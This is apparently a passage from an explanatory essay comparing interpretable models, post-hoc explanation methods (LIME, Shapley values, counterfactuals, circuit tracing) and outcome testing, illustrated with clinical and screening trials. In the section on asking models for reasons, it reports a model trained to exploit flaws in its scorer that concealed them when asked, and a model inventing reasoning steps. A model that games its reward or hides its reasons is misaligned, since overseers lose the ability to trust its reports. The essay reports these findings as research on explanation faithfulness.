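The additive model matched the boosted trees, and the compact models scored about 0.01 lower, which means they misranked about one more pair of people in every hundred.

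Average scores hide some datasets on which a readable model does badly. In *XNNTab* (2025), plain logistic regression came close to XGBoost on three of seven datasets, but on another it scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, while XGBoost scored 0.97. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.93 on that dataset, so the low score was mainly due to the choice of readable model. Billa and colleagues tried 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes. A developer therefore has to try several before concluding that readable models perform much worse.

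Additive models can also miss an effect that appears only when three facts coincide, because they usually include pairs of features but not larger combinations. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) tested this on artificial data where most of the signal came from combinations of three features. The EBM did hardly better than guessing the average every time, while a method that allows larger combinations had less than a tenth of the EBM's error. On real data, the second method had 32% less error in predicting the noise of aircraft wings, but the two did equally well on a diabetes dataset.

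The strongest evidence against the claim that readable models are nearly as accurate as unreadable ones comes from newer benchmarks. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 they judged to be realistic tests. They tuned each method thoroughly and rated it by how often it beat the others. By these ratings, the best method, a neural network, should beat the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a readable model, about 83% of the time. The margins were usually modest, though. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14% less error than the EBM. If the EBM's AUC were 0.90, an improvement of that size would raise it to about 0.914. The EBM still did better than random forests, which nobody can read.

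Since then, *pretrained tabular models* have taken the lead. Developers first train a large network, mostly on artificial tables, to recognise patterns in tables. A hospital then gives it past patients' records along with a new patient's, and it makes a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million weights. Such a model is about as unreadable as a predictor can be, because each prediction depends on those weights and on the whole table of past patients.

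Prior Labs ran its models on the same 51 datasets and came first. It tested no readable models, but both studies tested LightGBM, which allows a rough comparison. In 2025 the best method for each dataset had on average 8% less error than LightGBM, and by September 2026 it had 16% less. If the EBM fell behind in proportion, the best black box would now have an AUC of about 0.92 where the EBM has 0.90. It would rank about eight pairs of patients in a hundred wrongly instead of ten.

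It is less clear how much of this lead a hospital would see. The 51 datasets suit a random split into training and test cases, but a hospital always predicts for later patients and may buy a model built elsewhere. On a separate benchmark that includes such cases, carefully tuned ordinary neural networks remained slightly ahead of the pretrained model when the data was split by time or by group. These networks are also black boxes, so the result does not directly support readable models, but it does show that a lead on one kind of test may not carry over to another.

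Rudin also objects that benchmarks keep the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team read their models, noticed faults in the data and fixed them. Erickson and colleagues also say that better-prepared features could change their rankings. Being able to improve the data this way may well favour readable models, but a single project is weak evidence of how much.

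On tabular data, then, readable models have gone from being almost as accurate as black boxes to being less accurate by a small amount that a hospital can measure. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument against accepting even a small loss, which is that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. That seems right as a principle, but a better AUC does not establish that patients will do better. The pneumonia network had the best accuracy on past patients, and hospitals that followed it could still have had worse outcomes.

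### Images, speech and free text

A curve for each input can help explain a model when the data are in a table, because an input such as age means something by itself. It would explain nothing for an X-ray or a recording, where a single pixel or instant has no meaning alone. Deep networks build their own features from this raw material, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes them as generally the best models where data are plentiful.

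Rudin accepts that networks are far ahead on images and proposes making them more readable. One design, tested on photographs of birds, compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures that it has stored as typical. It might match the head to one sparrow's head and the throat to another's, and add up the similarities to name the species. These matches are the actual basis of the decision, and the network was about as accurate as the one it was built from. With a design like this, a radiologist could notice if the network was matching the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs. But a separate network layer still determines what counts as similar, so a person can see that two patches matched without knowing whether the reason was their shape, texture or lighting.

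Readable models are even harder to use when the input is free text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin's advice dates from a time when institutions could still choose between a readable model and a black box, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes limiting what the language model decides. If someone applied for a benefit by letter, the language model would only extract facts, such as income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of named facts with stated probabilities linking them, would then work out whether the person is eligible, and the applicant could challenge any link.

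Workday's newer grades are a partial example of the same idea, since a language model checks each job requirement and the results determine the grade. The weak point is the step where the language model turns text into facts. If it reads "between contracts" as "unemployed", the decision can be wrong even if every later step is correct. Leonelli calls this step the most technically uncertain part of the design, and has so far proposed an architecture but no test results. But an applicant can check an extracted fact much more easily than a score produced directly from the letter.

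Many records combine numbers with text, such as a patient's file with lab values and doctors' notes. The newest pretrained tabular models accept text and images alongside numbers. A hospital that insists on a points-based score has to leave the notes out or pay someone to turn them into variables the score can use.

### Models too large to read

Models designed to be readable can still grow too large for people to follow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. The first REACH VET model had 61 weights, and the EBMs in Krishnamoorthy's tests had more parts on average than the XGBoost models.

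Counting parts somewhat overstates how hard the EBM is to read, because a person looks at a curve as a whole and doesn't read its hundred values one by one. A doctor can also understand one patient's score by looking at the few curves that contributed most. But an auditor who wants to know what the model would do to everyone has to go through all the graphs, and a few hundred are too many for most auditors. Developers can limit the number of parts in advance. In those tests, cutting the model from over 2,000 parts to about 135 lowered AUC by roughly 0.01, which seems an acceptable loss in a courtroom, where a defendant may have only an hour with a lawyer.

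Model multiplicity also limits what a reader can learn from one set of curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared methods of fitting additive models on ten datasets, and four of the methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points. If their curves differ, these scores give little reason to trust one method's curves over another's as a description of the patients.

### Clear features that are bad proxies

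A readable model can still be unfair. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised one of the earliest points scores for predicting who would break parole, and it added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Even prior arrests, which look more neutral, depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

Rudin replies that people can detect and debate bias more easily when they can see it, and the Burgess score supports this. The reply is weaker when the bias lies in the outcome a model is built to predict, as with the care-management score that Obermeyer's team studied. A short points score for predicting cost would have made sense line by line and still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

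A feature's small role can also reassure readers too much. Liyanage and Thayasivam fitted an EBM to US census data to predict income, and sex was the fourth most important feature. When they penalised differences between predictions for men and women, sex fell to tenth and the AUC hardly changed. But the census data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so the model could still sort people partly by sex. Comparing its predictions for men and women would show whether it did, and nobody needs to be able to read the model to do that.

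### Who would sell a simple model

A company can charge for every COMPAS assessment, but nobody can charge much for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin considers this the main obstacle to using interpretable models, and thinks only policy can overcome it. The vendor profits from secrecy and complexity, while mistakes harm the prisoner or patient. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* adds that companies have already invested heavily in black boxes, so they have a reason to sell explanations for them instead of replacing them.

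Simple models also take more work to build than they appear to. Developers need to know the subject well enough to choose meaningful features, and Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly search for small models take much longer to train. This extra work is minor for a model that will score thousands of defendants, but a small school district may not have anyone who can do it.

Rudin suggests that a government or charity could pay a lump sum for a model and release it to the public. Vendors sometimes object that people would game a published formula. Rudin replies that gaming mostly results from poorly chosen features, since someone who raises a well-designed credit score should have become a safer borrower. This is convincing for features like paying debts on time, but less so for the words in a résumé, which an applicant can easily change.

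She also proposes two laws. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, puts the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. That forecast looks doubtful now, because if pretrained models are slightly more accurate on most tabular datasets, a vendor could satisfy the law by pointing to an advantage of 0.01. A court or regulator would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability. The milder law would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see what it would gain before agreeing to use a model it cannot read.

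## The case for explaining black boxes after the fact

Hundreds of hospitals already use models they cannot interpret, such as Epic's second sepsis model, and a nurse who gets an alert can't wait for someone to build a simpler one. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Defenders of such explanations argue that institutions will keep using black boxes, often for good reasons, and that patients, applicants and staff need explanations they can use now.

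One of those reasons is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree with Rudin that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they point out that the most accurate models for large datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. These complex models are now only slightly more accurate than simple ones on tables of data but much more accurate on images and free text, so the argument is stronger for reading X-rays than for predicting rearrest.

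In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) add that an explanation method that works on any model lets a buyer compare competing products and can still be used after a vendor replaces its product. They also think explanations can expose faults that accuracy tests miss. In one medical dataset, patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model that relied on them would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, but a list of the facts behind a single prediction would have included the ID number.

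In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) start from the person affected by the decision. They argue that an explanation should help that person act, and that an institution can provide one without revealing the model's inner workings.

Rudin objects that an imitation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. Most post-hoc methods explain one output at a time, so they only have to be right about that case and others like it. This only partly answers the objection, because a patient who hears the explanation can't tell which other cases it applies to.

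| Method | Question it addresses | Who can use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which facts mattered most in cases close to this one? | Clinicians, and developers looking for faults |
| Shapley values | How much of this score does each fact account for? | Developers, auditors and staff who work with the scores |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change would have reversed the result? | The decision subject |
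| Tracing inside the network | Which internal steps led to this output? | Researchers with access to the weights |
| Asking a language model | What reasons does the model give in words? | Anyone |

### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues call their method LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Suppose a black box predicts that a patient has flu. LIME makes thousands of copies of the patient's record, removes some symptoms from each at random, and runs the black box on every copy. It then fits a short formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the real record. The doctor might see that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

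If *f* is the black box and *x* is the patient, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that gives the lowest value of

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Each *z* is an altered copy, and *π<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) is larger the more the copy resembles the patient. The squared term measures how far the formula's answer is from the black box's. *Ω* penalizes complexity, and the researchers used it to limit the formula to a fixed number of facts, such as ten. In 2016, explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

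Their experiments suggest that LIME is good at exposing shortcuts. They trained a model to tell online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the two subjects, the model was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of these words fell to 89% on the original test but rose to 69% on the web pages. People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, were good at picking the better version once they saw the explanations.

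In another test, the researchers trained a model to tell huskies from wolves using 20 pictures, deliberately chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After LIME highlighted the parts of the pictures that influenced the predictions, three still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

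Snow obviously doesn't make a dog a wolf, but faults in medical models can be harder to spot. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders, and a doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" among the model's reasons might have found it sensible.

LIME usually fits a weighted sum, which works badly if facts matter mainly in combination even among cases close to the patient's. The software can measure how well the sum fits the altered copies, so it can at least warn the user if the fit is poor. LIME can also miss a reason that its building blocks can't express. If a model labels photographs as old because they are sepia, pointing to particular patches won't explain this, since every patch is sepia.

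Someone must also decide how similar a copy has to be to count as close. Wachter and colleagues found that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of a fact's importance, even when the black box has only one input. They doubted such explanations were much use to anyone except programmers, since nobody had studied how to convey these limits to the public.

### Dividing up the credit

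A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a share of the credit or blame for an output. The most studied kind uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk score of 0.80 and uses two facts, A and B. With neither fact known, the score would be 0.30. With only A it would be 0.50, and with only B it would be 0.40. The amount each fact adds depends on which one comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

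| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.20, which together account for the rise of 0.50. For *d* features, the share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

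*N* is the full set of features, *S* is a group that doesn't include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee call the resulting explanations SHAP values. They proved that no other way of adding up credits satisfies three conditions: the credits account for the whole score, a missing feature gets none, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. LIME also produces a sum of credits, but with its usual settings it can violate the first or third condition. LIME's fitting procedure gives Shapley values if the altered copies are weighted in a particular way.

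An exact calculation needs a score for every possible group of features, and 20 features form more than a million groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes ways to avoid this. Software can sample some of the orders, or use the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly. Related methods for images show the credits as a coloured overlay on the scan.

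Defining "not known" is harder, because most models need a value for every feature. Suppose software passes only applicants who have both a degree and a licence. Comparing a successful applicant with someone who has neither gives the degree and the licence half the credit each. Comparing the same applicant with someone who has a degree but no licence gives the licence all the credit. Both answers are correct, but a rejected applicant who sees only one cannot tell which comparison the employer made.

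Explanations are harder to interpret when the facts a model receives are correlated. A model might receive a defendant's home district but ignore it, giving a risk score of 0.8 to people with prior arrests and 0.2 to everyone else. Half of all defendants have prior arrests, but in this defendant's district 80% do. The defendant has prior arrests and scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above the average. If the explanation software fills in an unknown arrest record using defendants in general, it attributes the full 0.30 to arrests and nothing to the district. If it uses defendants from the same district whenever the district is known, it attributes 0.21 to arrests and 0.09 to the district. A defence lawyer could easily take the second result as proof that the model raises people's scores because of where they live.

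Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution rests on assumptions, and propose a checklist for stating them. They also warn against reading attributions as causes. In the pneumonia data, for example, an attribution could correctly show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, even though asthma doesn't protect patients.

### The smallest change that would reverse the result

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have changed the output, as when a lender says it would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed less. Wachter and colleagues want institutions to provide these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. The EU's highest court said in 2025 that this kind of information might be enough to explain an automated decision.

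To find a counterfactual, software keeps the model fixed and alters the person's record. It solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the person's real record, *x′* is the altered one and *y′* is the desired result. The software keeps increasing *λ* until the altered record gives a result close enough to *y′*, while keeping the distance *d* between the two records small. The researchers suggest measuring that distance as

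$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD*<sub>k</sub>* is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much feature *k* typically varies between people. Dividing by it puts income in pounds and age in years on a comparable scale. Adding up the differences this way also tends to produce answers that change only a few facts.

The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. The researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With a cruder measure of distance, the software produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student, though US averages normally stop at about 4. It also produced values such as 0.3 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. With the measure above, and race limited to its two real values, the results made more sense. For example, the network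 would have predicted average grades for one Black student if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been White.

That student would have learned something important about a network whose 941 weights are hard to interpret. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result. Wachter and colleagues accept that statistics on many people are probably better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

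Counterfactuals are easier to check than the other explanations because the reported change either reverses the result or doesn't, though the software may miss a smaller change that would also reverse it. Counterfactuals also reveal less of a company's formula than full disclosure would.

Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice. Wachter and colleagues trained another network to predict diabetes. For one woman, they found that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 169.5. She could use this to check for a laboratory error, but she can't choose her insulin level. The method also treats facts as if they could change independently, though someone who earns more may also have changed jobs. The researchers suggest offering a range of counterfactuals, so that the person may be able to act on at least one. Even then, the lender may have retrained its model by the time the applicant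 has paid off the debt.

The method can fail completely for images. Changing many pixels by amounts too small to see can reverse a network's output, and a radiologist would learn nothing from comparing two scans that look identical.

### Looking inside the network

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Some researchers instead try to identify the steps in between, which is difficult because a single unit in a network often helps represent several concepts.

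A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes the list of numbers *h* that a layer of the original network produces and rewrites it as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Developers train it to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h - b - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

Each column of *D* is one pattern, *z* gives the strength of each pattern, and *b* is a constant. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing *h*, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. In the earlier example of two units that stored three concepts, a patient with both surgery and diabetes produced (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that had learned the three patterns could express this as one part surgery plus one part diabetes. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it.

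Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and warn that a pattern people can read may not be one the model uses. Changing a pattern can alter the output by a route the network wasn't using before. Information may also be present when its pattern is inactive, because another pattern may carry it. An auditor who found the "female" pattern inactive for an applicant couldn't conclude that the model had no information about the applicant's sex. The same autoencoder trained twice on the same data may also find different concepts, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

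*Circuit tracing* also tries to show how such patterns affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a language model with components that are easier to interpret. In a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. To study a single prompt, they added corrections that made the two models' outputs match exactly, although nobody can interpret those corrections. They then drew a graph of how the patterns strengthened or weakened one another and removed its less important parts.

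Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances. The graph showed that the patterns for pregnancy and blood pressure activated patterns for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the researchers had not mentioned, and that these activated patterns for its symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia patterns in the original model, its most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that the graph had shown as the alternative diagnosis.

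That experiment is much better evidence about the model's inner steps than a list of important words would be. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from the successes. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work. The original method also didn't explain *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on.

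Researchers have since reduced some of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of attention. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label the graphs automatically, though it tested this on only one model and 15 reference graphs. Outsiders can now trace some models with the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). This requires the model's weights, so an employer that rents a closed model over the internet can't do it.

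A newer approach translates a model's internal numbers into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original numbers. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This helped the team trace the problem to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

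These descriptions can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation. An auditor could use them to look for signs that a hiring model had inferred an applicant's sex, but would need another test to tell whether this affected the score. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that "oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers, can produce plausible explanations of reasoning that never took place.

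### Asking the model for its reasons

An employer or doctor who uses a language model can ask it why it gave an answer, or tell it to write out its reasoning before answering. This takes almost no effort, requires no access to the model's weights, and produces an explanation that anyone can read. Workday's newer software similarly gives recruiters a short explanation for each job requirement.

The model's text may or may not match the process that produced its answer. In the pregnancy case, it largely did. The model wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, and suppressing the patterns for preeclampsia changed its answer. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model recommended asking about chest pain and wrote that this would affect how urgently he needed care. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether urgency had played any part in that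 recommendation. In another case, the model started from an answer it had been given and worked backwards, making up an intermediate step that would lead to it.

Training can also affect which reasons appear in a model's explanations. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, and it then did not disclose them when asked. A vendor could similarly train a hiring model never to mention an applicant's age, and its explanations would omit age whether or not age had affected the result.

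A written reason can still be useful when people can check it independently. If a model recommends asking a pregnant patient about her eyesight because she may have preeclampsia, a doctor can judge whether that advice is medically sound, however the model arrived at it.

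## The case for testing instead of explaining

A doctor who checks a model's advice against medical knowledge is judging the result, not the steps that led to it. Some philosophers and doctors would judge whole systems by their results too. They think a hospital should demand proof that a model helps patients, and that explanations of its outputs matter much less.

People who favor testing over explanation mainly cite medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued from such cases that hospitals should choose models by tested accuracy. Patients are harmed when a hospital prefers a simpler model that misses more illness.

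London accepts that structural engineers should be able to explain a bridge, because they know nearly everything that affects whether it stands. Doctors know far less about the body. London says "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine; *“Just” accuracy?* quotes this remark but disputes his conclusion. Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

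The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective is a hard case for this view, because the fault would have improved its score on an ordinary accuracy test. London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die given the usual care. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide whom to send home, which nobody had tested. London would therefore limit each model to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That rule is sensible, but in this case the researchers noticed the problem only because they had a readable model. A trial of sending low-scoring patients home could also have revealed it, but the trial would have had to send people with asthma home.

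*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) adds that current explanations are a poor substitute for testing. A coloured overlay on a scan shows which area was important to the model's output, but not which feature of that area mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have noticed themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers test a system on many different populations and show that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't bear more of the harm. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, people should still use explanations to audit systems and catch flaws.

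Many people who write about medical ethics support this view. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of 44 papers on AI decision-support systems, found 27 that did not consider explanations a general requirement and 17 that did.

### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the argument a general form in 2021, under the name *computational reliabilism*. On this account, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. People trust thermometers for this reason, without knowing the physics. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes Durán and Jongsma's condition that the algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results".

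Statistics can supply the evidence. If a model gets a share *e* of *n* test cases wrong, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is roughly

$$e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 test cases, its true error rate is probably between 8% and 12%. We can estimate this without inspecting the model's weights. But as Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the estimate is reliable only if the test set is large enough and future cases resemble it.

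Testing also requires someone to know the right answers. Doboszewski and Elder study astronomers who reconstruct pictures of black holes from sparse radio data that many different pictures would fit. They conclude that astronomers should trust an opaque method only where other methods can check it independently, and that there is then little need to make it explainable. A hospital often has such a check on a sepsis alert, but an employer has none on the applicants it rejected.

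### What adequate testing involves

Someone independent of the vendor has to test the model on patients whose data was not used to build it, preferably at several hospitals. Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model showed that the vendor's own figures are not enough.

An overall error rate can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. A model that is right for 92% of 900 patients from a majority group and 72% of 100 patients from a minority is right for 90% of patients overall. Testers can report each group separately, but the estimates for small groups are imprecise. If ten of the minority patients have the disease and the model detects seven, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

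Even an accurate model may help nobody, because staff may ignore it or have no good treatment to offer. The best way to find out whether a model helps is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to care with or without the model, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

The comparison with medicines is weakest after the trial ends. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, year after year, but a model's accuracy depends on local scanners, records and patients, and the vendor may replace the model with a new version. A hospital has to keep checking the model for as long as it uses it.

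### A randomised trial in breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI software could safely reduce that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

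The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and a good screening programme leaves few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
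| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI support passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 against 93, but that difference could easily be chance. The university also reported that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

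The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it needs some care. Sensitivity in this trial is

$$\frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. Standard reading may have found many of the other 65 at a later round, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Some may never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. Two years of follow-up can't separate these possibilities or show whether fewer women will die.

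Even so, this is much better evidence than hospitals have for most of the models they use, and nobody had to explain a score to get it. The radiologists could still check the images themselves, but a second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested software whose output they could not check by eye. The software used mammograms that radiologists had judged clear to estimate which women were nevertheless at high risk. Researchers then compared high-risk women who were assigned to an extra MRI scan with those who were not, 1,315 women in all. According to *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026), early detection counted as having failed if a woman had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm or one that had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months this happened to 26.1 women per 1,000 without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

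If the groups were about equal in size, those rates mean roughly 17 women in one group and three in the other. Numbers that small leave the exact benefit uncertain. The trial also can't show that the software selects women for the scan better than a simpler method would, because every woman in the comparison had a high score. But it gives a doctor a good reason to offer the scan to a woman with a high score, even though neither knows what the software detected.

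Trials are slow. MASAI's final results came out almost five years after the first woman joined, and the trial had used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Version 2.1 is probably an improvement, but a clinic that buys it is relying on a trial of version 1.7. England began a larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026, and nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

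### Whether people are any easier to explain

Supporters of testing also object to demanding more insight into software than into the person who would otherwise decide. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Judges justify a sentence by citing facts and aims, and nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that software's decisions should be explained in the same way, and that the explanations need not describe its inner workings.

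Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested whether people overestimate their understanding of human decisions. Young (2022) describes the experiments in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*. Online participants read about either an expert or an algorithm that had to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease on an MRI scan or choose a job candidate from a video interview. Those who read about the expert rated their understanding of the process higher than those who read about the algorithm. When other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision, ratings fell for both, but further for the expert, and in some cases the difference disappeared.

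The team's explanation is that people assume an expert thinks as they do. In a further experiment, participants who first considered how they differed from a radiologist became less confident that they understood the radiologist, while the same exercise with an algorithm made no difference. These results are good evidence of an illusion of understanding, but weaker evidence that experts and algorithms are equally opaque, because they measure what the public believes about decisions rather than what an expert could explain if asked.

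A more serious problem is that the outcome of a case can depend heavily on which judge hears it. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 20 defendants, working from identical files. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposals ran from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Congress later introduced sentencing guidelines to reduce such differences, but such differences persist elsewhere. In 2007 Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Each judge could presumably have given reasons, but no applicant could have learned from them how much the choice of judge mattered. Finding that out required statistics on many cases.

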